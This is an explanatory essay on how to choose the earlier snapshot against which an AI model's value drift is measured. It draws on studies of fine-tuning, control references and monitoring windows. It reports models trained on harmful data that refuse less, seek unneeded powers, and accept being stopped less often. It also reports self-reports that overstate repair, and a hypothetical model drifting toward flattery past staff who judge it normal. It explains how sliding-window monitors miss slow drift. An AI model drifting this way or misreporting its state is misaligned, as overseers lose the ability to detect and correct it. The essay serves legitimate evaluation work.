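# Choosing the earlier self or snapshot from which to measure value drift

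## What it means to measure drift from an earlier self

Value drift is a change over time in what an agent (a person, an organisation or an AI system) cares about or is disposed to do. Measuring it requires a starting point, usually an earlier self, such as a person's convictions at twenty-five or a copy of an AI model that its developer saved on the day of release. The amount of drift measured depends on which starting point is used. A woman of fifty may have moved a long way from her views at twenty but hardly at all from her views at forty.

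Suppose a company tests the values of an AI model, approves it for use, and then updates it twenty times. Someone asks whether the current version still has the values that the company approved. The company could ask the current version, which takes the least work but gives the weakest evidence. It could repeat the old test and compare the new answers with the original ones. If it kept a copy of the approved version, it could also question both versions side by side.

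Something similar has already happened to models that companies rent from a provider. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups, and how much, when the founders differed only in name and university. The first round, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third model from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. A firm using that model would have been affected without changing anything itself. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, so an audit could still count after the tool's underlying model had changed.

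### The basic terms

A *snapshot* is a record of an agent at one time that someone can still consult. Examples include a saved copy of a model and a person's dated statement of values. The saved model is more useful because one can still ask it questions that nobody thought of when it was current. The *reference*, or anchor, is the snapshot or set of snapshots to which one compares a later self. The *probe set* is a fixed list of questions or situations that one puts to every snapshot, and the *judge* is the person, model or rule that scores the answers.

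*Drift* is a lasting change in values or dispositions relative to a stated reference. A single odd answer does not count as drift. The claim "the model has drifted" is incomplete without a reference, just as "the town is forty kilometres away" is incomplete without a starting point. The term is neutral, since an agent can drift towards better values.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective as it works on its own for a long time. This can happen even if nobody has changed the model's stored values, whereas drift between snapshots is a difference between two versions of the agent.

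### How a language model comes to have earlier selves

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that developers save at one of those steps. Anyone with the file can run it years later and question the model as it was then, whereas few people leave a comparable record of their earlier selves.

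Training runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and it picks up facts, language and many attitudes. The result, the base model, continues text but makes a poor assistant. The stages after it are called *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In *preference optimization*, which comes next, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one of which somebody has marked as better. Direct preference optimization, which *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes for readers from psychology, trains the model directly on the pairs to prefer the better answer. An older method first trains a second model to predict the human preferences, then rewards the language model for answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference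 copy. An earlier snapshot can therefore serve as an anchor during training, before anyone sets out to measure drift.

Real training recipes have many steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a stage that taught the models to handle long documents. After that they used supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and, finally, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. They released all the intermediate checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with checkpoints from every major stage. Most developers who publish weights publish only the final ones, so outsiders have no earlier self to compare them with.

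Researchers can use checkpoints from each stage to identify where in training a disposition arose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for political and social values in *Value Drifts*, and their experiment illustrates all the terms above. Their probe set had 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. They put these questions to checkpoints throughout post-training and sampled five answers to each question from each checkpoint. GPT-4o served as the judge, estimating how far each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two authors checked a hundred of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

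Averaging over a topic gives a value *v* for each stance, between 0 and 1. The size of the drift from checkpoint *t* to a later checkpoint *t′* is a subtraction:

drift(*t*, *t′*) = *v*(*t′*) − *v*(*t*)

Supervised fine-tuning on real conversations between users and a chatbot raised a small Llama model's share of neutral responses on immigration by 0.38. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same base model was fine-tuned on a synthetic set of instructions, its neutral share rose by only 0.01, and it moved 0.15 towards support. Preference optimization on a standard dataset had less effect than fine-tuning on the real conversations, lowering the neutral share on immigration by 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the method.

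Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values and that preference optimization rarely resets them. They measured each stage from its own starting point, so the modest drift they report for preference optimization is relative to a model that fine-tuning had already changed. Because drift here is a difference, adding the figures for successive stages of one training run gives the drift from the base model. A developer who tested only the last stage would see little change and could easily miss where the values came from.

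### Three things that can change between two readings

A reading is what the judge returns after an agent answers the probe set under particular conditions. If a second reading differs from the first, the agent may have changed, which is what the measurement is meant to detect. But the test conditions may also have changed, or the judge may have. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of one AI model review the same sample of conference submissions, and the share on the accept side fell from 82% to 12%.

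The conditions that matter include details as small as the wording of a question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas in paired forms, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". A model with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last, with a combined bias of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If researchers gave that model the "approve" form one year and the "oppose" form the next, its moral views would appear to have reversed. Careful comparisons therefore fix many settings. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open chat models across successive releases, fixes the exact revision of each checkpoint, the numerical precision of the weights, the rule for picking each next word, the prompt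 template, the sample of questions and the rule for reading an answer off the output.

Models must be compared under equal conditions, but drift may still not show. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. Kaplan compared it with a *control reference*, a copy put through the same process without the suspected cause of drift. In this case, the copy was fine-tuned on correct advice only. Both models were asked whether they would take resources or powers beyond what their task needed. With reasoning switched on, they were indistinguishable, about one percentage point apart. With reasoning off, the model with the harmful training gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Both comparisons were fair, since the two models had the same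 setting each time, but a tester would have reported no drift from the first and a great deal from the second, so each finding holds only for the conditions tested.

The line between the agent and its conditions is also partly a matter of definition. Facchini distinguishes two changes a provider can make while keeping the same model name. It can alter how it delivers the model, through new safety filters or default settings, or it can replace the model. An engineer who identifies the agent with its weights will treat a new filter as a change of conditions, while a customer, who sees only the whole service, may reasonably say that the agent changed. Either definition works if the person reporting drift states which one they are using.

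### Why the agent's own view cannot settle the matter

Suppose the company asks version twenty whether its values are still good. It will approve of them if they haven't changed, but also if they have, because the standard it uses to judge them has probably changed too. The company therefore can't use the answer to tell whether the values have changed. Kaplan makes this point about language models, whose descriptions of themselves come from the same parameters whose change is in question. People have the same problem. A man who has come to care more about money and less about candour will judge that change by his new priorities.

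Answering "are your values the same as before?" requires knowing the earlier values. People can draw on memory, though their later convictions can influence what they remember. A language model doesn't remember being an earlier version, so it can only guess unless someone shows it that version's records.

Still, self-reports carry some information. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which has the side effect of making models broadly harmful, and then retrained them on the correct answers. Before the retraining, the harmful models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, without being shown examples of their own behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of the argument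 above. The models could report that their conduct had changed because they evidently still used the word "harmful" in roughly the ordinary way. If their idea of harm had shifted along with their conduct, they would not have rated themselves as more harmful.

The same experiment also shows that self-reports can overstate a repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, retraining lowered the trivia models' average self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The levels are not strictly comparable, because the harm score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Still, the self-ratings improved much more than the behaviour did, and the gap came mostly from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on those models' self-reports would have declared the repair finished too early.

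### The central difficulty

If the agent's present view will not do, one needs a reference outside it. The trouble is that somebody has to supply the reference.

1. A claim of drift compares a later self with something, so it needs a reference.
2. Some self chose that reference, or chose the rule that picked it out. It may have been the agent, its developer, or an earlier version of either.
3. Whoever chose had values at the time, and those values affected which snapshot looked sound, typical or worth keeping.
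4. Those values may have drifted before the choice. The chooser may then have picked a snapshot that already contains the change, and a comparison with it will show little or nothing.
5. Checking the chooser for drift takes another reference, which brings back step 1.

Suppose the third of the twenty updates made the model more willing to flatter its users. The staff worked with it daily and came to see its manner as normal. After the fifth update, they kept version five as the official reference because it seemed to them to represent the model at its best. Version twenty closely matches version five, so the report to management says that the model's values have held steady. Every number in the report could be correct, but the comparison misses the increase in flattery because version five already had it. People do the same when they reread old letters and pick the one that sounds most like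 "the real me", which is likely to be the one that agrees with what they think today.

The distance between version five and version twenty on a given probe set is the same no matter who chose those versions or why. But if the chooser's own values have drifted, being close to version five may not mean being close to what we meant to preserve.

### How far values moved, and whether for the better

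A reference can help establish how far an agent's values moved and, with enough snapshots, when they moved, but it cannot establish by itself whether the change was an improvement. The model in Facchini's audit lost about a fifth of its preference for elite graduates relative to its 2025 reading, and many people would welcome that drift. Anyone who used the harmful trivia models as the reference would be right to record their retraining as drift. One person may give up a conviction after noticing that it conflicts with another, while someone else loses the same conviction through a head injury. A questionnaire could show the same amount of drift in both people.

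Judging whether a change is for the better or worse requires a standard, which usually comes from how the answers are scored. Kaplan reports drift as a fall in the share of "aligned" answers, after deciding in advance which answer to each type of question counts as aligned, such as declining extra resources. Kaplan presents these choices as a matter of judgment. Someone who rejected them could accept every figure in the study and still dispute that the models had become worse. A difference from version one doesn't by itself show that a later version is worse, though this is easy to assume when version one is the version that passed the tests. Trust in version one may be justified, but it has to rest on evidence about version one, and comparing later versions with it adds none.

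The work follows a rough order. Someone first picks a surviving snapshot and decides whether to keep it as the permanent reference or update the reference as new versions arrive. The standard of judgment has to stay the same throughout, or at least change in ways that one can correct for. Before treating any difference as drift, one needs to know how large a difference chance alone produces when a snapshot is compared with itself. The next questions are when a change began and whether successive changes go in a consistent direction. If no single snapshot deserves to be the reference, comparing many may narrow down which ones are unusual. If none of them can be trusted even then, the people responsible for the agent still have to decide what to do with it.

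## Choosing among the available snapshots

A developer who wants to know how far a language model has drifted can usually choose from several earlier snapshots. One is the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Others are the model just after supervised fine-tuning, the version the developer approved for release, and the last version that people outside the company examined. The developer can also build a control reference.

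People face a similar choice. Someone can compare herself with who she was when she first made a commitment, when she reached a later resolution after long thought, or last year. Suppose a woman vowed at twenty to give away half her income, decided at thirty after long thought to give a tenth instead, and has given a tenth ever since. She has drifted far from her first commitment, but not from her later resolution or from who she was last year.

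### Before and after fine-tuning

A comparison with the pretrained model covers everything post-training did, intended or not. It misses attitudes the model picked up in pretraining and kept, because both versions have them. It also mixes changes in values with changes in how the model answers. Pretrained models are poor at answering questions, so Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question to prompt a reply.

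Some of what looks like a new stance may also be a new habit of refusing to answer. Bhatia and colleagues used WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, for fine-tuning, and 72.3% of the examples they sampled on their topics were neutral. Of the 500 neutral examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that learns to refuse questions about immigration will count as more neutral, just like a model that learns to weigh both sides.

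Starting from the fine-tuned model avoids much of this trouble, since both versions can then hold a conversation. But the comparison leaves out the effect of fine-tuning itself, which was where most of the movement happened in these experiments. Bhatia and colleagues trained four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen3 family, with between 3 and 8 billion weights each. Besides the size of each drift they measured its *drift time*:

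drift time = (steps until the stance is close to its extreme) / (all steps in the stage)

The extreme is the highest or lowest share the stance reaches during the stage, and "close" means within its 95% confidence interval. The small Llama model's rise of 0.38 in neutral responses on immigration had a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, out of roughly 6,000, so most of the rise had happened by about the first checkpoint. A developer who treated a copy from a tenth of the way through fine-tuning as the model's starting point would have missed nearly all of the rise.

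Choosing the fine-tuned model rather than the pretrained model as the reference can reverse the direction of the measured drift. On immigration, fine-tuning raised the neutral share by 0.38, and direct preference optimization then lowered it by 0.12. The final model was therefore less neutral than the fine-tuned model but more neutral than the pretrained model, by 0.26.

Preference optimization can have a larger effect when the preferred and rejected answers take different stances. In the standard datasets, the two answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style, so the model could learn little about values from them. Bhatia and colleagues therefore had another model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, direct preference optimization moved the small Llama model 0.53 towards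 support on immigration. With data like these, the fine-tuned model would be a useful reference, because preference optimization caused a large change after it.

The older method penalises the model for straying from a reference copy, which here was the fine-tuned model. On the same data, it produced no measurable movement towards support. Anyone who then measured drift from the fine-tuned model would find very little, at least partly because the training had penalised that drift.

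Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar pattern in commercial models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the finished models. The two sets behaved much alike on moral dilemmas, on harmful and harmless requests, and on a coding task that allowed cheating. This surprised the team, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. If it does hold more widely, a developer who starts measuring after supervised fine-tuning will often report that a model's safety behaviour has been stable, and will have no record of how it arose.

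### The approved version and the last one that outsiders examined

The version approved for release is the natural reference for checking whether customers are still getting what the developer signed off. Everyone can agree on which version it was, which helps in a dispute about responsibility. But comparing later versions with it can't reveal a fault that the approved version already had. For example, Kaplan's model whose training was three-quarters harmful would probably have passed a test for power-seeking if the testers had left its reasoning switched on.

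European rules already use approved models as references. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer do less testing on a new model if that model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Normally, a model qualifies as a reference only if it has gone through the full risk assessment and the developer has judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

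As an exception, models that were already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, as long as they meet the other conditions. This makes the transition easier for developers, but although a model from early 2025 may have been safe, its release date isn't evidence that it was.

The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and have no known difference that would materially raise the risk. A developer doesn't need an independent external evaluation if its model meets these tests, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. So the last version that outsiders examined may be several releases older than the last one the developer approved.

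That older version is the better reference for someone who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word. Comparing the current model with it shows what has changed since independent evaluators last examined the model. The Code counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Such evaluators are also less likely than staff to have grown used to the model's manner. In the earlier example, where a company's third update made its model more flattering, outsiders who arrived at version eight might have noticed the flattery that the staff had come to see as normal. If they hadn't tested for it, though, they would have approved version eight with the flattery still in it.

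### A control reference

All the references so far differ from the current model in everything that happened in between. A control reference differs, ideally, in one thing only. Kaplan's control and the copies trained on harmful advice had the same 6,000 medical questions, the same settings and the same amount of training. With reasoning switched on, the control and the copy whose training answers were all harmful compared with the unmodified model as follows:

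| Share of acceptable answers | Unmodified model | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |
| Declines resources or powers it doesn't need | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |

The model trained on harmful advice refused harmful requests 24.8 percentage points less often than the unmodified model. A hospital deciding whether to deploy it would need this figure, because it measures the whole change from the model the hospital started with. The model refused 16.3 points less often than the control. Someone deciding whether to clean up the training data would need this second figure, because it estimates how much of the change came from the advice being harmful.

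The remaining 8.5 points are the gap between the unmodified model and the control. Training on good medical advice seems to have made the model somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests. In this comparison the gap was small enough to be due to chance, but it was 31 points with reasoning switched off and 19 points in a Llama model. A team that used only the unmodified model as its reference would probably attribute too much of the change to the harmful advice. If it used only the control, it could clean the data, see the difference from the control disappear, and release a model that still refused less often than the original.

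For other dispositions, the choice of reference hardly matters. After the harmful training, the model declined unneeded resources or powers less often, by 11.1 percentage points relative to the unmodified model and 12.1 relative to the control. The control mattered much more when Kaplan used a published method to read traits from the model's internal activity. Training on correct advice alone shifted the reading for power-seeking, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Yet the model trained on correct advice didn't behave any worse on that disposition. Without the control, a researcher might have mistaken the shift from correct advice for a sign of danger.

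Controls also have weaknesses. Building one requires the original weights, the training data and a specific suspicion about what caused the drift. If the cause lies in training that both copies share, they will drift in the same way and comparing them won't reveal it. Matched training data can also be hard to find. When Kaplan repeated the experiment with financial advice, only the risky answers were available, so another AI model wrote the prudent ones. The two sets matched in length and tone, but some of the measured difference could still come from the change of writer.

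Kaplan advises organisations that fine-tune their own models to test the control and the unmodified model side by side. People can rarely make such a comparison for themselves. If a manager wonders whether promotion changed her, the nearest thing she has to a control is a colleague who joined in the same year and turned the promotion down, but the two will differ in many other ways.

### Which snapshots survive

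An earlier model can serve as a baseline only if someone kept it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model in significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts for at least as long as the company exists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, repeats the commitment with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that Anthropic will try to preserve them even if the company closes. The commitment was still in effect in December 2026.

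When Anthropic first promised to preserve model weights, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. But its wording covers finished models that people used and doesn't mention the pretrained model or the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, so the snapshots that would show the most change may be the least protected. The developers of Olmo 3 published all their intermediate checkpoints, which gave outsiders a much better choice of reference.

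Stored weights are also of little use to people who can't run them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026, so requests to it now fail on the platforms Anthropic operates. In Huang's study, this model's answers to moral dilemmas leaned heavily towards "no", but outsiders can no longer use those platforms to question it alongside its successors and see whether they lean the same way. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative work when a model is retired. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception, under which that model stays open to paying subscribers and, on request, to people who want to run it from their own programs. Anthropic hasn't promised this for other models.

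A model can also remain available while the conditions of an old test disappear. Bhatia and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next word is. The 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface no longer accepts a temperature, so someone who had recorded a Claude model's answers at a chosen temperature could not repeat the test through that version.

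### Weighing the candidates

A good reference should meet four criteria:

- other people gathered evidence at the time that its values were sound;
- it dates from before the suspected cause of the drift;
- its abilities are close to those of the later model;
- its records are complete enough for someone to repeat the test.

The evidence should come from the snapshot's own time, because a test done today depends on today's standards. The people who choose the questions and score the answers will have spent years working with the model's successors. A surviving model can always answer new questions, though, and sometimes that's the best one can do.

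Similar ability matters because a model may give different answers, or none, for reasons that have little to do with its values. In Kaplan's main tests, the unmodified model almost never reached its text limit before answering. The control, a copy trained on correct advice, did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the harmful copy did so on 40%. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, so the scores cover only finished replies. In this respect, the control is a fairer match for the harmful copy than the unmodified model is.

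Besides the weights, one needs a record of the exact questions, the settings, the scoring rule and preferably every answer. Kaplan kept all the answers and could later rescore many of them with a different judge. Companies that sign the European Code must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

In practice these criteria conflict. Suppose the company with twenty versions now suspects that the third update made its model more flattering, and that outside testers examined version eight. Its choices might look like this:

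| Possible reference | Evidence from others at the time | Free of the suspected cause | Ability close to version twenty | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | None | Yes | No | Weights only |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning | None | Yes | Partly | Weights and a few tests |
| Version one, which the company approved | Only the company's own tests | Yes | Partly | Good |
| Version eight, which outsiders examined | Strong | No | Mostly | Good |
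| Version three, rebuilt without the suspect data | None | Yes, if the suspicion is right | Partly | Good |

Version eight has the best evidence behind it, but it already contains the third update. Comparing it with version twenty would show little or no increase in flattery, even if the suspicion is correct. Version one is the better reference for this question, despite its weaker evidence, because it predates that update. Comparing the rebuilt version three with the original can then show whether the suspect data caused the change.

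The order changes if the question is different. Version eight is the right choice if the company has no particular suspicion and a customer wants to know whether the model is still close to a version that independent reviewers found acceptable. Age is then mostly a drawback, because older snapshots tend to have weaker abilities and less complete records. A control can sometimes narrow the gap in ability, but nobody can go back and collect evidence that was missed at the time.

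### Choosing before seeing the results

With five possible references, a developer could run all five comparisons and publish the one it likes best. In Kaplan's experiment, a company selling the fine-tuned model could report that refusals fell by 16.3 points, while a critic could report a fall of 24.8. Both figures would be accurate, and a reader who saw only one couldn't tell that the other existed.

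A team can bias its choice of snapshot without intending to mislead. If it finds a worrying difference from version one, it will naturally ask whether version one was a fair reference, which it would not have asked had the difference been small. Every candidate has some weakness, so the team will find one and may switch to version five in good faith.

Kaplan ran into a related problem when choosing what to measure. A preliminary run tested seven dispositions, and the largest fall, about 18 points, was in turning down unneeded resources or powers. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that disposition and set the main comparison before running the next experiment, where the fall was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, since the largest of several results is often partly due to chance. Similarly, a reference chosen because it gave the largest drift would tend to overstate drift, and one chosen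 because it gave the smallest would tend to understate it.

The simplest protection is to write down the reference, the question it is meant to answer and the reasons for choosing it before anyone sees a result. Naming a substitute as well is useful, because a reference can turn out to be unsound for reasons unrelated to the comparison. Under the European Code, if a safe reference model loses that status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the testing it had skipped. A developer that changes its reference for any reason can publish the results from both the old and new references, so that readers can see what difference the change made.

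## Comparing with the first snapshot, the previous one or a moving window

A developer who releases a new version every few weeks must choose a starting snapshot and decide whether to compare every later version with it or move the reference forward over time. The second decision matters most when values drift slowly, because a reference that moves along with the drift can hide it.

Engineers who monitor streams of data face the same decision. They use the term *concept drift* for a change in the process that generates the data, as when a factory sensor degrades. To detect it, a program compares recent data with a reference window, which is a stretch of earlier data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, surveyed the methods and sorted the reference windows into four types. Each has a counterpart for the snapshots of an agent:

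- A *fixed* window keeps the same data until someone resets it. For an agent, this is one snapshot, such as the approved version of a model, that serves for every later comparison.
- A *sliding* window keeps its length but moves forward as new data arrive. The counterpart is the previous version, the version four back, or the average of the last four.
- A *growing* window keeps its starting point and takes in all the data since. The reference is then the average of every version so far, and the first version counts for less each time.
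- An *implicit* window is a model trained on the earlier data. One could train a classifier on the approved version's answers and have it flag later answers that look unfamiliar.

People often use an implicit reference without noticing, as when they say a friend isn't herself lately. According to Hinder and colleagues, the weakness of implicit windows is that a trained model may not react to changes unrelated to what it learned. For example, a classifier that recognises the approved version by its punctuation will not flag a loss of honesty.

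Fixed and sliding windows also give different results after a sudden change. Suppose a model's honesty score falls by six points in one update and stays there. If each version is compared with the previous one, the difference appears once and then returns to zero, even though the model hasn't recovered. The six-point difference from the original version remains for as long as the score stays down.

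Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used both a sliding and a fixed reference. On standard test streams, they compared each window of data with the one just before it. On a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, an online retailer, they compared each successive portion with a single reference from before the drift. The fixed reference took much less computation. It also meant that any change in the results had to come from the current data, whereas a sliding reference could itself have caused the change.

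### A slow decline over twenty updates

Suppose an approved model scores 100 on a probe set about honesty, and each of the next twenty updates lowers its score by one point. The company has set an alarm to go off when the score is at least five points below the reference. Leaving chance variation aside, the readings look like this:

| Updates so far | Score | Below the approved version | Below the previous version | Below the version four back | Below the average of all earlier versions |
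|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | n/a | 1 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 95 | **5** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 91 | **9** | 1 | 4 | **5** |
| 20 | 80 | **20** | 1 | 4 | **10.5** |

With the approved version as the reference, the alarm goes off after the fifth update. Comparing with the previous version always shows a drop of one point, and comparing with the version four back never shows more than four. Neither comparison sets off the alarm, even though the model has lost a fifth of its score, and neither would after fifty updates. With the growing average as the reference, the alarm goes off after the ninth update, because the average falls about half as fast as the model's score.

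The general rule is short. If no single step moves the score by more than *d*, the difference from a reference *L* steps back is the sum of *L* such steps, so

reading ≤ *L* × *d*

An alarm set at *T* therefore cannot detect steady drift slower than *T*/*L* per step. Here that limit is 5/4, or 1.25 points per update, and the model is losing only one. The company could compare with the version five back instead, which would catch this decline but miss a decline of half a point per update. It could also lower *T*, but if *T* is too low, chance differences will set off the alarm. With a fixed reference, *L* grows with every new version, so a steady decline of any speed eventually sets off the alarm.

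Averaging several versions makes a sliding window even less sensitive to slow drift. The average of the last four versions is only 2.5 points above the current one. Hinder and colleagues warn that a poor split between two windows can also hide drift, because each window holds an average over time, but they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is rarely a problem in practice.

The same thing happens to people. Someone who starts by giving away 30% of her income and gives one percentage point less each year can always tell herself that she is giving about as much as last year, but after twenty years she is giving only 10%.

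### Random changes also add up

A fixed reference has the opposite problem. Suppose each update is equally likely to move the score one point up or down. Many of the steps cancel out, but rarely all of them, so the score usually differs from the reference even though the updates don't favor either direction.

Suppose the steps are independent, each of size *s*. The squared distance after *n* steps is the sum of *n* squared steps plus the products of each step with every other. Since those products average out to zero, the average squared distance is *n* × *s*², and

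typical distance from the first snapshot = *s* × √*n*

With one-point steps, the typical distance is about 4.5 points after twenty updates, 5 after twenty-five and 10 after a hundred. The score has about a 53% chance of being five or more points from its starting value at least once in the first twenty updates, and about a 99% chance in the first hundred. So an alarm triggered by movement in either direction will almost certainly go off eventually, even if nothing is pushing the model either way.

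Such an alarm is still correct about the distance. If the honesty score is five points lower, the model is answering less honestly on those questions, however the change came about. But the company can't conclude that something in its training is pushing honesty down, or that the fall will continue. To find that out, it would have to test whether the separate steps tend to go in the same direction.

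Comparing with the version four back gives a steadier reading in this case. Its typical distance from the current version is *s* × √4, or two points, however many updates there have been. This correctly indicates no large recent change, but the steady decline would look similar, at four points instead of two. A company can easily report both figures, using the approved version to measure how far the model has moved in total and a recent version to measure how fast it is moving now.

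### Murder-Gandhi

The blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about this kind of change in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts.

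Gandhi then gets the same offer repeatedly. He decides that he could safely take five pills, which would leave him with 95% of his original pacifism. But 95%-Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism, decides about the sixth pill. If each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous, 95%-Gandhi will take five more pills, 90%-Gandhi another five, and so on until he is killing people.

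The numbers are the same as in the company's example. After twenty pills, Gandhi has 80% of his pacifism left, yet no version of him has accepted a change that he considered too large, because each version measured the change from himself. A model can drift in the same way over a series of updates if the people who approve each update have grown used to the previous one, or if the model helps to judge its own successor.

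Alexander finds it odd for Gandhi to refuse even the first pill, since he would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that nobody might ever notice. He suggests that the original Gandhi set a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills or, if he doesn't trust himself, give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that gains special value as a dividing line. The arrangement works only if 95%-Gandhi can't swear a new oath at 90%, as he would like to.

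The friend matters because they haven't taken any pills. For a company, the equivalent would be a limit that neither the current model nor the team responsible for it can change without someone else's agreement.

The oath is an imperfect model for measuring drift. It protects the original values only because the original Gandhi swore it. If he had thought of it after three pills, with the same tolerance of five, he would have set the limit at 92%. Gandhi also knows exactly what each pill does, whereas a company has to measure the effect of each update. And the oath would work just as well to preserve terrible values, if someone began with them and was slowly losing them.

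### An experiment that measured drift from the start

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring AI models that repeatedly revise their own work. The system measures cumulative drift from the initial model, because large fluctuations from one cycle to the next could otherwise mask a long-term trend.

Sahoo and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each of up to twenty cycles, the model answered, the system evaluated the answer, and the results went into a new prompt asking for a better answer. They describe each cycle as producing an improved model, but only the prompt changed and the weights stayed the same. The experiment is therefore more like an agent drifting while it works than a series of retrained versions.

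The system's drift index combined four signals, each comparing the current answer or answers with the initial ones:

- *Semantic* drift is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers' meanings.
- *Lexical* drift is the difference in how often each word or part of a word appears.
- *Structural* drift covers format, such as length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
- *Distributional* drift compares the spread of recent answers with the spread of the initial ones.

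The weights in the index were 0.38, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.29, in that order. Sahoo and colleagues derived them, and a threshold of 0.44 for stopping the process, from people's judgments of which answers had drifted in a trial on 18 tasks with three cycles each. In the main experiment the index averaged 0.335 and was highest for truthfulness, at 0.354. On average it rose early and levelled off after three to five cycles.

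Those figures suggest that the answers stayed fairly close to where they started, but they are weak evidence about values because the four signals mostly track wording, format and the distribution of outputs. An answer that doubles in length gets the maximum score for change in length, even if it makes the same claims. A long answer that changes its verdict from "no" to "yes" may barely change the vocabulary signal. In the truthfulness tasks, separate checks found 170 violations of the rules for acceptable answers, 91 of them fabrications, while the average drift index stayed well below the threshold.

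The results also conflict on how many tasks converged, meaning that the answers stopped improving noticeably. One passage gives the share as 27.5%, but the count beside it, 173 of 189, is 91.5%. Another passage gives 91.5%, the summary table gives 91.0%, and a chart caption puts the share that did *not* converge within twenty cycles at 72.5%. These figures are therefore poor evidence that the process stabilizes.

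Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the baseline is already misaligned, their system may not reveal it.

### The reference copy used in training

Developers also choose between fixed and moving references during training, when the reference actively restrains the model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reference is a frozen copy of the model, typically from after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Training then aims to maximise

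reward − *β* × (distance from the reference)

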